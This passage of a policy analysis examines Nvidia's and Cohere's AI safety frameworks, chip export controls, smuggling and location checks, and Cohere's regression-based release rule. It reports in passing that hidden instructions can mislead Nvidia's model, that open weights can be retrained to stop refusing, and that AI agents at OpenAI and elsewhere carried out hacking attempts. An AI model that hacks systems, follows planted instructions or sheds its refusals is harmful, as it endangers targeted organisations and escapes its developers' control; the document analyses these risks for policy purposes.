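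Nvidia's protective tools can help companies defend Ultra against attacks, but they won't stop someone who wants its help with a crime, because that person will not install them. The tools include small models that screen what goes into and comes out of a larger one, such as the moderator that Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety* describes. A newer version of that moderator checks text and images against 24 categories of harmful content in 12 languages. A bank that uses Ultra to answer customers can install it to block many attacks, and certainly should, given how easily hidden instructions can mislead Ultra.

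Nvidia also leaves much of the remaining work to its customers. In the main card, it asks developers to make sure that the model suits their industry and to address "unforeseen product misuse". It also advises against removing guardrails unless the user adds similar ones. This advice does not replace testing the model before release, because the people most likely to misuse Ultra are also the least likely to follow it. Sharing some of the work with customers still makes sense, since Nvidia can't know every use in advance and careful customers will follow the advice.

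A better defence for Nvidia is that Ultra may add little danger because stronger open-weight models are already available. Someone planning a cyberattack could download DeepSeek V4 Pro instead. I find this fairly persuasive for a model in Ultra's position, but it depends on facts that Nvidia hasn't provided.

It would have to name a stronger open model that somebody had tested thoroughly and found safe, or show that Ultra gives an attacker nothing new. Ultra's speed might count as new. By Nvidia's measurements, it produces text 5.9 times as fast as GLM-5.1 on the same hardware, so an attacker could make several times as many attempts for the same money. Nvidia ran the two models with different software, which may account for part of the difference.

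### What buying Hugging Face would change

In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, The Next Web reported. Nvidia publishes its weights on Hugging Face, where users downloaded the 50 most popular Nemotron repositories about 19 million times in the 30 days to August. The site also hosts models from many of Nvidia's competitors.

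The purchase would give Nvidia only limited extra control over its own releases. Nvidia can already delete its own pages or ask people to apply for access. It requires approval for some of Ultra's training data and could have done the same for the weights.

Owning Hugging Face gives Nvidia new power over copies that other people upload. One user, for example, has duplicated the repository of the Nemotron 3 Nano base model under the name STEM_Code. Nvidia could remove such copies, look for versions retrained to remove refusals, and perhaps warn people who had downloaded a model that turned out to be dangerous. This would make a withdrawn model harder to find, but it would not affect copies on private computers or on other sites, such as the Chinese platform GitCode, which hosts a copy of the 253B model's safety subcard.

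Owning the site would also make Nvidia responsible for distributing models it didn't build. Its framework covers the model files, software packages, online services and AI systems Nvidia provides, and has no procedure for a dangerous model that another developer uploads. Nvidia would need to decide when to take one down, and who would decide when the model belonged to a competitor or a large buyer of its chips.

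## Whether a chipmaker's safety commitments should cover the chips it sells

Nvidia has far more influence over advanced AI through its chips than through Nemotron, but its safety framework contains no commitments about the chips. The Seoul commitments did not require any, because they cover only the signatories' own "frontier AI models and systems", as worded in AGORA's copy. A rack of chips becomes an AI system in this sense only when a customer runs a model on it, and the customer is then responsible for the model.

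Simkin and colleagues mention Nvidia's processors only as tools for testing and preparing data. They do suggest know-your-customer checks, in which a company verifies who it is dealing with, for "users with high output needs", meaning people who send many requests to an Nvidia model. The framework does not cover a company that buys 30,000 chips to train its own model.

Nvidia therefore does not break any promise by leaving its chips out of its safety framework. There is still a good case for including them, but that case supports only some of the possible measures.

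### Why chips are easier to control than models

Compute governance means monitoring or limiting AI development through the hardware it needs. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues set out the main reasons for it in 2024. Outsiders can detect large collections of chips, measure their computing power and prevent particular buyers from getting them. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips. Model weights are much harder to control because anyone who has them can copy them for almost nothing.

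Frontier training also takes chips in bulk. An H100, Nvidia's main chip for AI training in 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers usually train with. A large training run might get 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, so:

4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP per chip

10²⁶ ÷ (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000 chips

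A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold for a frontier model under California's law, would keep about 32,000 H100s busy for three months. Nvidia rates the B200, from its later Blackwell generation, at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At the same 40 percent of its rated speed, a B200 does about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days, so the run would need about 14,000 of them. Nvidia has since begun selling a still faster generation, Vera Rubin. Any limit should count computing power, because a limit on the number of chips would soon be out of date.

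Large chip orders are easy to notice, so a seller can see that a company is about to gain the ability to train a large model before there is any model to test. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that in November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the export of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each to G42 and the Saudi company Humain. If the chips were all B200s, either order could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. Of the two companies, only G42 signed the Seoul commitments.

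Counting chips is much less useful once a model exists. Someone who wants to misuse Nemotron 3 Ultra needs only eight H100s. Better training methods also reduce the number of chips needed for training. With a tenfold gain like the one Magic claims, 3,200 H100s could train a model that would otherwise require 32,000.

### The evidence on smuggling

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, so a chip that disappears from a data centre in Malaysia may well have gone there. In early October 2026 Nvidia called the diversion found so far insignificant compared with the computing power China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which cited MIT Technology Review.

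Two months later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was less dismissive. He told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had followed export law and had never knowingly diverted its chips.

In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In November 2025 it had indicted three others over an alleged smuggling route through Thailand and Malaysia. If a chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, a billion dollars buys 25,000 chips. That many H100s would provide most of the computing power for a 10²⁶-operation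 training run, and that many B200s would provide more than enough. The charges are unproven, and the total could still be small compared with all of China's computing power. But if the charges are accurate, the quantity is not "insignificant", because it could train a frontier model.

The case closest to Nvidia concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia's chips. The Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled some of them to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export law and will cooperate. Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

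### Screening customers and reporting large orders

The least intrusive commitment would be to check, before a sale, who owns the buyer, where it will put the chips, who will use them and whether the order makes sense. A two-month-old firm with no data centre should have to explain an order for 5,000 chips. Such checks would catch crude front companies and would cost Nvidia little, since it already has to collect much of the information for export control.

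For safety purposes, Nvidia could also ask buyers whether anyone will use the chips to train a frontier model and, if so, whether that developer has published a safety framework. A buyer could lie, but a false written answer would give Nvidia grounds to stop supplying that buyer.

Screening becomes less reliable with every resale. Huang told the senators that the smuggled chips had come from "our customers' customers' customer", a company Nvidia may never have heard of. Screening also depends on someone acting on what it finds. Huang testified that he learned of a federal investigation into Megaspeed sometime in 2024, but Nvidia did not put the company on its no-sale list until the summer of 2025, after it was obstructed while trying to inspect some shipments.

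Huang also said he had not told Nvidia's board about his relationship with a Megaspeed executive. A screening policy should therefore let compliance staff refuse a customer without the chief executive's agreement. Nvidia has since created a chief compliance officer role that will report to the board as well as to Huang, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That should make it easier to refuse a favoured customer.

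Nvidia could go a step further and tell a government whenever a buyer's total purchases passed a set amount of computing power. The threshold could be, for example, a tenth of the chips needed for a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 1,400 B200s. A start-up that bought 1,000 in January and 1,000 in June would pass it in June, perhaps months before it had a model to test. Officials could then ask the start-up how it planned to test the model.

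This would be a much clearer trigger than any in Nvidia's current framework, because Nvidia could tell from its own order book when a buyer had passed the limit. Customers would probably object if Nvidia published their orders, but the Seoul commitments already let a company share sensitive details with its home government instead.

Reports like these would reveal little about Microsoft or Meta, which announce their data centres anyway. They would be more useful for unfamiliar buyers, but such a buyer could avoid being reported by splitting its order among several companies with the same owner or by renting chips from a cloud provider. To detect split orders, Nvidia would have to screen its customers well enough to identify their owners, then add up purchases by owner.

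### Resale terms and location checks

Nvidia could require buyers to admit inspectors, notify it before reselling or moving chips, and impose the same terms on the next owner. This would help it identify some of the companies further down the chain. Losing access to future chips is a serious penalty for a cloud company that needs each new generation to compete, but a minor one for a company that exists only to smuggle one shipment. Inspections alone don't solve this, because a warehouse manager can show an inspector 500 servers and ship them the next day.

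Automatic location checks can run every day. In the method that has attracted the most interest, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A chip in Singapore can answer a Singapore server within a millisecond or two, while a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, needs at least 26 milliseconds for the round trip. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, says researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s.

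The reply has to come from the chip itself. If a smuggler can extract the chip's secret key, a cheap computer in Singapore can send the reply while the chip runs in Shenzhen. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip, but a missing reply is still useful if Nvidia knows which chips should be responding. If 500 chips in Malaysia stop responding for a week, Nvidia can send an inspector and hold back the next delivery. It won't recover the 500 chips, but it can avoid supplying 5,000 more.

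Nvidia already has a tool that can do part of this. Fleet Intelligence, introduced in 2025, is free software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. A program on each server collects readings without changing anything and sends them to a cloud service run by Nvidia, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The software also uses communication delays to check whether a chip is where it should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

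On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate testimony, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. According to Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Nvidia said that the tool already monitored more than 100,000 chips and that it would keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

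Making Fleet Intelligence compulsory is a substantial change of position for Nvidia. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed a bill requiring location checks because it considered the checks new, untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that of course they could do the checks. Nvidia has not confirmed his account, but the new requirement suggests it now considers some form of checking practical.

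The requirement leaves large gaps. It does not apply to other kinds of foreign buyer, such as server resellers, through which chips may also go missing. Nvidia had not said when the requirement would take effect, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company had disclosed no penalty for customers that don't comply. Even a perfect location check would miss a Chinese developer that rents chips lawfully installed in Malaysia, because the chips would be in their expected location.

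### Checking what the chips compute

Attestation could in principle fill that gap. A chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about itself that an outsider can verify. Fleet Intelligence already uses attestation on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but only to confirm that the parts are genuine and their configuration hasn't been tampered with. It does not reveal whether a chip is training a frontier model or doing other work.

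Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral student at Harvard, proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the weights they are working on. The developer would keep its training data and settings so that an inspector could later repeat a short stretch of the training and check whether it produced the recorded fingerprints. This could expose a developer that reported a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP when it had used 10²⁶.

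The method requires the inspector to see some of the developer's most valuable secrets, and two runs of the same calculation can differ slightly even when nobody cheats. It also misses chips that nobody monitors. Its main limitation is that it shows how much training took place but not whether the resulting model is dangerous. Nvidia shouldn't promise workload attestation for every customer yet, but it could reasonably promise a trial with a few willing cloud companies.

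### Disabling chips from a distance

A chip could be designed to work only with a current digital licence. Foster plans to introduce a bill next year that would require a licence to operate an advanced processor, and each chip would have to verify the licence before connecting. Remote disabling is the only measure here that could make a stolen chip useless to the thief.

Choosing how long a licence should last is difficult even if nobody attacks the licensing system. If licences lasted 90 days, a thief who stole newly licensed chips could finish the whole training run calculated above. A one-week licence would give the thief much less time, but if the licensing service failed for more than a week, every honest customer's chips would shut down too.

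Nvidia rejects the idea entirely. Its slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware.", appears in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page for the location bill. The security argument for Nvidia's position is serious. Anyone who controls a disabling mechanism can use it, including a hostile state that steals the signing keys or a US president who wants to win a trade dispute. Hospitals, banks and power companies increasingly run software on these chips. An attacker could shut down thousands of organisations at once, and Nvidia might have to replace the chips to fix a hardware flaw, so smuggling would have to be extremely dangerous to justify the risk.

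Designers could reduce the risk by requiring several independent keys, or by slowing chips instead of stopping them. But nobody appears to have shown that such a system would be safe across millions of chips, so Nvidia is right not to promise one.

The argument is much weaker against location checks, because a program that can only read data can't turn off a hospital's computers. The program does collect sensitive information about where customers keep their chips, and Nvidia would have to protect that information well. But the company evidently considers collecting it acceptable in its own product.

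The Action Fund claims that the location bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars anyone from interpreting the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch". A chipmaker could still add one voluntarily, and a later law such as Foster's could require one.

### What a seller can see, and what it could lose

Nvidia cannot see what its customers compute, and many would not want to tell a supplier that builds competing models. Chatbots, advertising systems and climate models all depend on multiplying large tables of numbers, so Nvidia cannot set a risk threshold for a chip as a developer can for a model. This is a good reason not to hold Nvidia responsible for what a customer's model does, but it does not justify ignoring who is buying enough chips to train one. Nvidia could ask those few buyers about their plans without monitoring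 anyone's calculations.

Cloud operators are better placed than a chipmaker to monitor computing jobs. They know who pays for a job, how many chips it uses, how long it lasts and how much data passes between the chips. If a customer reserved 14,000 B200s for three months, the operator would have good reason to ask whether they were for frontier training. It could also stop the job by closing the account, without any special mechanism in the hardware. Operators should therefore bear the main duty for rented chips. But Nvidia decides which operators get its chips and on what terms, so it can require them to ask customers about large jobs. A promise to do so would be more useful than a promise to monitor those customers itself.

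Buyers may also turn to rivals that impose fewer conditions. If they switched to Chinese chips, the United States would lose revenue and much of its influence over how companies use chips. Nvidia has long argued against government control over its sales. In January 2025, its executive Ned Finkle praised the government in *NVIDIA Releases Statement on Biden Administration's "AI Diffusion" Rule* for having "wisely refrained" from dictating how companies design and sell mainstream computers.

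How many customers would leave depends on the measure. Foreign buyers have good reason to avoid a chip that another government can turn off, but much less reason to avoid one that reports which country it is in. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that sells Nvidia servers in Malaysia, told Martin that the new export rules risked "vilifying an entire region" and delaying honest customers. He also said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped get its orders approved. The Action Fund similarly argues that location checks would let governments allow more exports because they could see where the chips are. This is plausible, but statements from one reseller and a campaign group are weak evidence for it.

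### US rules and bills in late 2026

The most important new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, issued it mainly to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they cannot buy. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs an export licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre giving "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, unless the final user is headquartered in the United States.

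The rule sets the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). In 90 days, 750 H100s could do about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of what Nvidia used to train Nemotron 3 Ultra, so the rule applies well below frontier scale. A customer would struggle to avoid the limit by renting from 43 separate data centres, because BIS adds together centres that share their work, and centres that don't would be of little use for a single training run.

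BIS expects sellers to check names against a list and also to keep records of how a foreign data centre screens its own customers. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, BIS expects sellers to treat the refusal as a warning sign that they must resolve before the sale. Sellers must also tell the recipient that changing to a restricted use later requires permission, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

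The rule may face a legal challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and had asked Congress for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. Nvidia warned in July that this bill could have "a material impact on our business". By 30 November, Nvidia was urging Congress to give the new rule a firm legal basis.

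Congress was also close to passing the Chip Security Act, the location bill that Foster sponsors. It would direct the Commerce Department to require location or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad and would require chipmakers to report suspected diversion. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) accepted regular inspections or certificates from American operators as alternatives to timed messages. That would give sellers useful flexibility, but a certificate is much easier to falsify than the speed of a signal.

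In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The leaders also agreed to include the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. As of 4 December, Congress had not passed the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

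### What a voluntary promise would add

Export law addresses a different problem from the Seoul commitments. It applies based on where a company has its headquarters and whether chips might reach a restricted country, not on whether the buyer tests its models for dangerous abilities. An American start-up with no safety framework can buy 14,000 B200s and put them in Texas without triggering any of the rules above.

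| Measure | US export rules in early December 2026 | What Nvidia could promise in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Customer screening | Checks on ownership, location and restricted uses abroad | Questions about frontier training and safety frameworks for large buyers everywhere, including the US |
| Reports of large orders | Reports on exempt sales to US-owned users in the five newly listed countries | A confidential report on any buyer that passes a set amount of computing power |
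| Resale terms | Notice that some later changes of use need permission | A duty to report every resale, with loss of supply as the penalty |
| Location checks | No general requirement, but the Chip Security Act would create one | Checks for all large foreign buyers, with a public count of chips that stop answering |
| Attestation of workloads | None | A trial with willing cloud companies |
| Remote disabling | None | Nothing, for now |

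Screening and reports of large orders would add the most to existing law with the fewest drawbacks. They would help officials find developers that have enough hardware for a frontier model but no plan for testing it, without revealing a customer's calculations or weakening the chip. Location checks are worth promising too, though they would add less if the Chip Security Act passed.

Nvidia should put these promises in its safety framework as well as in press statements. It announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement under intense political pressure, and it could quietly relax the requirement once the hearings were over. A year earlier it had led successful lobbying against a bill that would have given American customers priority for its chips, an aim it now says it supports. The Seoul signatories agreed to explain publicly any change in their approach, so if the requirement were part of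 the framework, Nvidia would have to give its reasons for dropping it.

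## How Cohere decides that a model is safe to release

Under Cohere's safety framework, a new model is ready for release if it does not perform significantly worse in its final tests than the models Cohere has already launched. Cohere depends on selling its models to banks, hospitals and government departments, and it wrote the framework with those customers in mind.

Cohere (2025) announced the Secure AI Frontier Model Framework on 11 February 2025 and presented it as part of its Seoul commitments. The company wrote that it was "not focused on speculative risks" but on the practical problems that businesses and governments have with AI today. The Seoul commitments mainly concern severe harms that have not happened yet, so Cohere started from a very different idea of what a safety framework is for.

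### From a list of risks to an approval

Cohere first lists what could go wrong. It separates malicious use of a model, such as producing material for cybercrime, from harm in ordinary use, such as a wrong answer that hurts someone. It also looks for weaknesses in the surrounding systems, using public lists of common flaws and known attacks on AI. The risks here include theft of the model and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data.

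Cohere says it concentrates on risks that are highly likely. Because catastrophes are usually unlikely, this leaves most of them out before anyone has considered how bad they would be.

Next, Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of each harm in the setting where a customer would use the model. It gives four examples, which it calls illustrative.

| Harm | Cohere's example | Likelihood | Severity |
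|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory output | Summarising job applications for a hiring manager | High | High |
| Insecure code | Writing code for developers who manage company data | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual abuse material | Asking a writing assistant for abusive stories | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Asking for code that would spread malware | Low | High to very high |

Both ratings are "low" because companies control how their staff use company systems. A bank employee who asks the office AI assistant to write a computer virus does so under their own name and may lose their job, while an anonymous user of a public chatbot risks much less. Cohere acknowledges that the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot.

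This is sensible, but it fits a careless or spiteful employee better than a criminal who has stolen an employee's password. The ratings also don't lead to any particular action, and Cohere doesn't say what combination of likelihood and severity would stop a release. Nvidia at least turns its ratings into a score and scores the hazard again after adding safeguards.

Third, Cohere applies safeguards. It cleans and rebalances its training data, and restricts access to unreleased weights more tightly than access to its other systems. Customers can choose between "Safety Modes". A publisher of history books might pick the contextual mode, which allows discussion of violence, while a company with a large workforce might pick the strict mode, which blocks violence, profanity and explicit content. Cohere also tries to reduce unnecessary refusals, which it notes can themselves be harmful. For example,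 a model that more often refuses to summarise applications written in other languages would disadvantage the people who wrote them.

Cohere watches for abuse and closes offending accounts when it can see how people use a model, but customers who run a model privately have to do the monitoring themselves.

Before a launch, Cohere's modelling team runs a final evaluation of the model's performance and safety. Outside specialists try to break into the software package that contains the model, and red teams try to make the model misbehave in realistic uses. In one exercise, the red team reworded safety instructions to see whether the model would still follow them. Cohere turned the results into a standard test for later models.

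The last step is approval by the Chief Scientist, to whom the chief executive has delegated the final decision. Naming one responsible person is better than leaving the decision to an unnamed committee, and the Seoul commitments ask companies to assign roles. However, Cohere doesn't describe its board or anyone outside the company reviewing the decision. It also doesn't say whether the Chief Scientist may approve a model that has failed the tests.

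It is no longer clear who has the power to approve releases. In August 2025 Phil Blunsom moved from chief scientist to chief technology officer, according to BetaKit's *Cohere secures $500 million USD at $6.8-billion valuation*. Joelle Pineau, formerly head of AI research at Meta, became Cohere's first chief AI officer, in charge of research and product development. By October 2026 co-founder Ivan Zhang was chief technology officer, according to a company statement quoted in Lupa.cz's *Ondřej Vlček znovu oficiálně ve světové kybernetické lize*. Pineau seems the most likely person to approve releases now, but Cohere does not appear to have said so publicly.

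### The case against catastrophic-risk thresholds

Unlike many developers, Cohere declines to set capability thresholds for abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It argues that research on whether such abilities will arise and lead to real harm is immature, and that many studies don't clearly explain how the harm would come about.

This objection is serious because if nobody knows how a model's score on a virology quiz relates to the chance of an attack, a company can't know whether 60 percent or 90 percent is dangerous. A threshold in the wrong place could block a harmless product or lead a company to believe a dangerous one is safe. Magic's 50 percent threshold has this weakness, since a coding score is weak evidence of what a model can do in biology.

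But Cohere demands much stronger evidence for catastrophic risks than for its own ratings. It rates malware as unlikely based on a plausible story about employers, without citing measurements. By that standard, a plausible story about a catastrophic risk should be enough to justify testing for it.

Cohere's own principle would allow such a test, because it covers risks that are "known, measured, or observable", and a company can measure an ability before anyone has used it to do harm. For example, Cohere could test now whether its best model can break into a practice network. If it waited to observe harm, the first observation might be a successful attack on a customer.

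### What the biorisk paper found

Cohere's main example of weak research is biology, and the company links to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024). Three of the paper's thirteen authors, including the first, worked for Cohere. The paper reviews four tests in which people used language models to gather information for a biological attack.

Cohere writes that such research does not systematically compare language models with other sources of information, such as the internet, but Peppin and colleagues list three of the four tests as having made that comparison. In a RAND study, 45 people received either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and the plans of those with the model did not score significantly higher. OpenAI also found no significant difference in a test with 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates. Anthropic reported a "minor uplift"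 from its Claude 3 model but did not give enough detail to judge it. The earliest test, with about a dozen students, had no comparison.

Cohere therefore describes its own source inaccurately. The comparisons did take place and mostly found little effect, which supports Cohere's case better than a lack of research would.

Still, tests of this size can easily miss an important effect. Suppose that 5 out of 50 people produce a workable plan with the internet alone, and 10 out of 50 do so when they also have a language model. The success rate has doubled, but the difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard. A finding of no significant uplift is therefore much stronger evidence against very large effects than against moderate ones.

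Cohere makes a stronger argument when it says that the research covers only part of the path to an attack. An attacker has to go from an idea to biological data such as a genome, make a live organism from it, grow and test the organism, and then release it. Peppin and colleagues found no experiments that linked getting information from a model to success in the later steps. They cite an estimate that only about 30,000 people have the necessary skills and materials. They conclude that a model is unlikely to present a risk if it has no specialised biological training and cannot help with those later steps.

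That would cover an ordinary office assistant. But Cohere also offers "deep customization", and its website has a section for healthcare and life sciences customers. A drug company could have a Command model trained on its own laboratory data, and the result might be the sort of specialised model that Peppin and colleagues want researchers to focus on.

The paper also says that dismissing the possibility of AI increasing biological risk "would be irresponsible", and that it is crucial to keep assessing new generations of models. Cohere adopted the paper's doubts about the evidence but not this recommendation.

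The evidence is also getting old. The models named in those four tests, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, date from 2024 or earlier. Command A+, which Cohere released in May 2026, is roughly level with Claude 4.5 Haiku, a model from a later generation than Claude 3. Cohere can't use tests of older models to show that Command A+ is harmless. Peppin and colleagues noted that OpenAI had already reported in 2024 that its o1 model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI judged the risk limited because non-experts would still lack laboratory skills.

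### Cyberattacks stopped being speculative

Events in 2026 weakened Cohere's argument most in cybersecurity. OpenAI revealed that its agents had organised to hack Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Google then disclosed hacking incidents of their own, according to BetaKit's *Cohere to acquire Czech AI cybersecurity firm Aisle*. The Canadian government reported an attempted hack of its national library and archives by AI agents. Attacks by AI systems are now "known" and "observable", even if they were not in February 2025.

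Cohere evidently agrees. In October 2026 it announced it would buy Aisle, a start-up whose AI searches software for security flaws. It explained that increasingly capable AI was transforming "both cybersecurity and the threats organizations face", as quoted in CNA's *Cohere moves to buy AI cybersecurity startup AISLE*. Aisle said it had found more than 500 new flaws in its first year, including 12 in OpenSSL, a program that encrypts internet traffic for banks and governments.

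The software's owners fixed those 12 flaws after Aisle found them. An attacker with the same ability could exploit such flaws instead of reporting them. Lupa.cz reported that Cohere and Aisle want to connect Aisle's security research with the development of Cohere's models, and that the findings may also serve as training material. If this works, future Command models will be better at finding flaws. Cohere should decide in advance how good a model may become at this before the company stops publishing its weights. Aisle's staff are well qualified to help set that capability threshold.

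No Cohere model appears to have been involved in these incidents, and Command A+ is much weaker than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A test might well show that it gives attackers very little help. The incidents are still a reason to run the test, and either result would give Cohere useful information for its customers.

### The bright line

Cohere considers a model safe to launch when tests "demonstrate no significant regressions compared to our previously launched model versions", meaning that neither performance nor safety has got significantly worse. Cohere calls this standard its "bright line" and says it investigates and mitigates any regression before deployment.

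Anyone with both models and the same tests can check whether a new model meets the rule, so it is much less open to argument than a judgement about whether a model is "dangerous". It is also firmer than Nvidia's approach, because it would delay the release of a model that got worse at avoiding biased answers. METR does not list Cohere among the companies with conditions for halting deployment, but this rule is such a condition, although it does not concern catastrophic harm.

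It also fits customers' concerns. Suppose a bank has spent six months checking that Cohere's current model summarises loan files accurately and fairly. When a new version arrives, the bank mainly wants to know whether anything it relied on has got worse. It could learn this from a regression test but not from a threshold for biological weapons. Software companies have long used regression tests for the same reason.

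The trouble is that each model only has to match its predecessor, so a series of small declines can go unnoticed. Suppose that Cohere gives each model 1,000 prompts that invite harmful answers, and the current model fails on 2 percent of them, or 20. The next model has a true failure rate of 2.4 percent and fails on 24. Chance could easily produce a difference of four. With this many prompts, the gap would have to be about 12 failures before it counted as significant, so Cohere launches the model. If the same thing happens with every release, the results are:

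| Release | Failure rate | Change from previous model | Change from original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0% | | |
| First | 2.4% | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
| Second | 2.8% | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
| Third | 3.2% | 0.4 points | 1.2 points |
| Fourth | 3.6% | 0.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Fifth | 4.0% | 0.4 points | 2.0 points |

The failure rate has doubled, and every model has passed. Cohere would need roughly 21,000 prompts per model to have an 80 percent chance of noticing the first rise of 0.4 points. It could use fewer prompts if it also compared each new model with the original. By the fifth release, there would be 40 failures against the original's 20, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. Cohere may already do something like this, since it tracks red-team results over time and writes of previous "versions" in the plural. It should write this comparison into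 the rule and add a maximum failure rate.

A fixed comparison would not help with the second problem, which is that a model can become more dangerous without failing more often. Suppose two models each receive 1,000 requests for a program that steals passwords, and each complies with 20. Only one of the older model's programs works, while ten of the newer model's do because it is much better at programming. Both have a failure rate of 2 percent, so the newer model satisfies the rule, although it has given criminals ten times as many working tools.

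This worry applies to Cohere's latest release, Command A+. *Introducing Command A+* (2026) reports that the model scored 25 percent on the command-line test Terminal-Bench Hard, compared with 3 percent for Cohere's earlier Command A Reasoning. On a test of customer service tasks with tools, the score rose from 37 to 85 percent. These are ordinary commercial skills, and the scores don't show that Command A+ is good at hacking. But a model that completes many more command-line tasks can probably also complete more of the harmful tasks it doesn't refuse. After such a large improvement, an unchanged refusal rate would be poor evidence that the risk had stayed the same.

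The rule also doesn't cover cases where there is nothing to compare. Command A+ supports 48 languages, while its most multilingual predecessor supported 23. In the 25 or more new languages, Command A+ can't be worse than an earlier model that didn't support them. Cohere could compare the new languages with English instead, but the rule doesn't require it. Command A+ also replaces four models, for general use, reasoning, images and translation, and Cohere doesn't say which one counts as the previous version.

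Finally, treating every worse result as a regression can count against a safer model. A stronger filter might halve the number of harmful answers but also make the model refuse more legitimate requests. The framework leaves the people running the launch to decide which change matters more.

### Open weights and the enterprise assumption

Cohere released Command A+ under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify it, even commercially. VentureBeat reported that it was the company's first model under that licence. In June, the Hugging Face page for the most compressed version, Cohere Labs' *command-a-plus-05-2026-w4a4* (2026), showed 86,408 downloads in a month. That figure probably includes repeated and automated downloads, but it is still far more than Cohere's 300 or so customers would likely account for.

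Cohere rated malware and child abuse material as unlikely solely because of the enterprise setting, which does not apply to these copies of Command A+. Someone who runs the model on rented chips has no employer checking their requests and has not agreed to Cohere's rules. Cohere (2026) applies its Usage Policy through commercial agreements with customers, and lists only the Apache licence terms for the open version. By Cohere's own reasoning about consumer chatbots, it should rate these harms again for the open version, but its framework includes no separate rating for open weights.

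Hardware is only a modest obstacle to running Command A+, which needs two H100s, a quarter of what Nemotron 3 Ultra needs, or a single B200. The Safety Modes offer little protection either, since users can retrain the model to stop refusing.

In June 2026 Cohere went further and released *North Mini Code*, an open coding agent that it calls its "first model for developers" and designed to need very little hardware. The malware rating matters most for coding, and individual developers work without the controls that Cohere expects from a large company.

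Cohere has good reason to publish weights, because many of its customers are governments and regulated companies that worry about depending on a foreign supplier, and a supplier can't take away a model they already have on their own machines. Cohere could also defend the release by pointing to stronger open-weight models, as Nvidia could for Ultra, but it does not appear to have published the evidence to support this defence.

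### What Cohere published about Command A+

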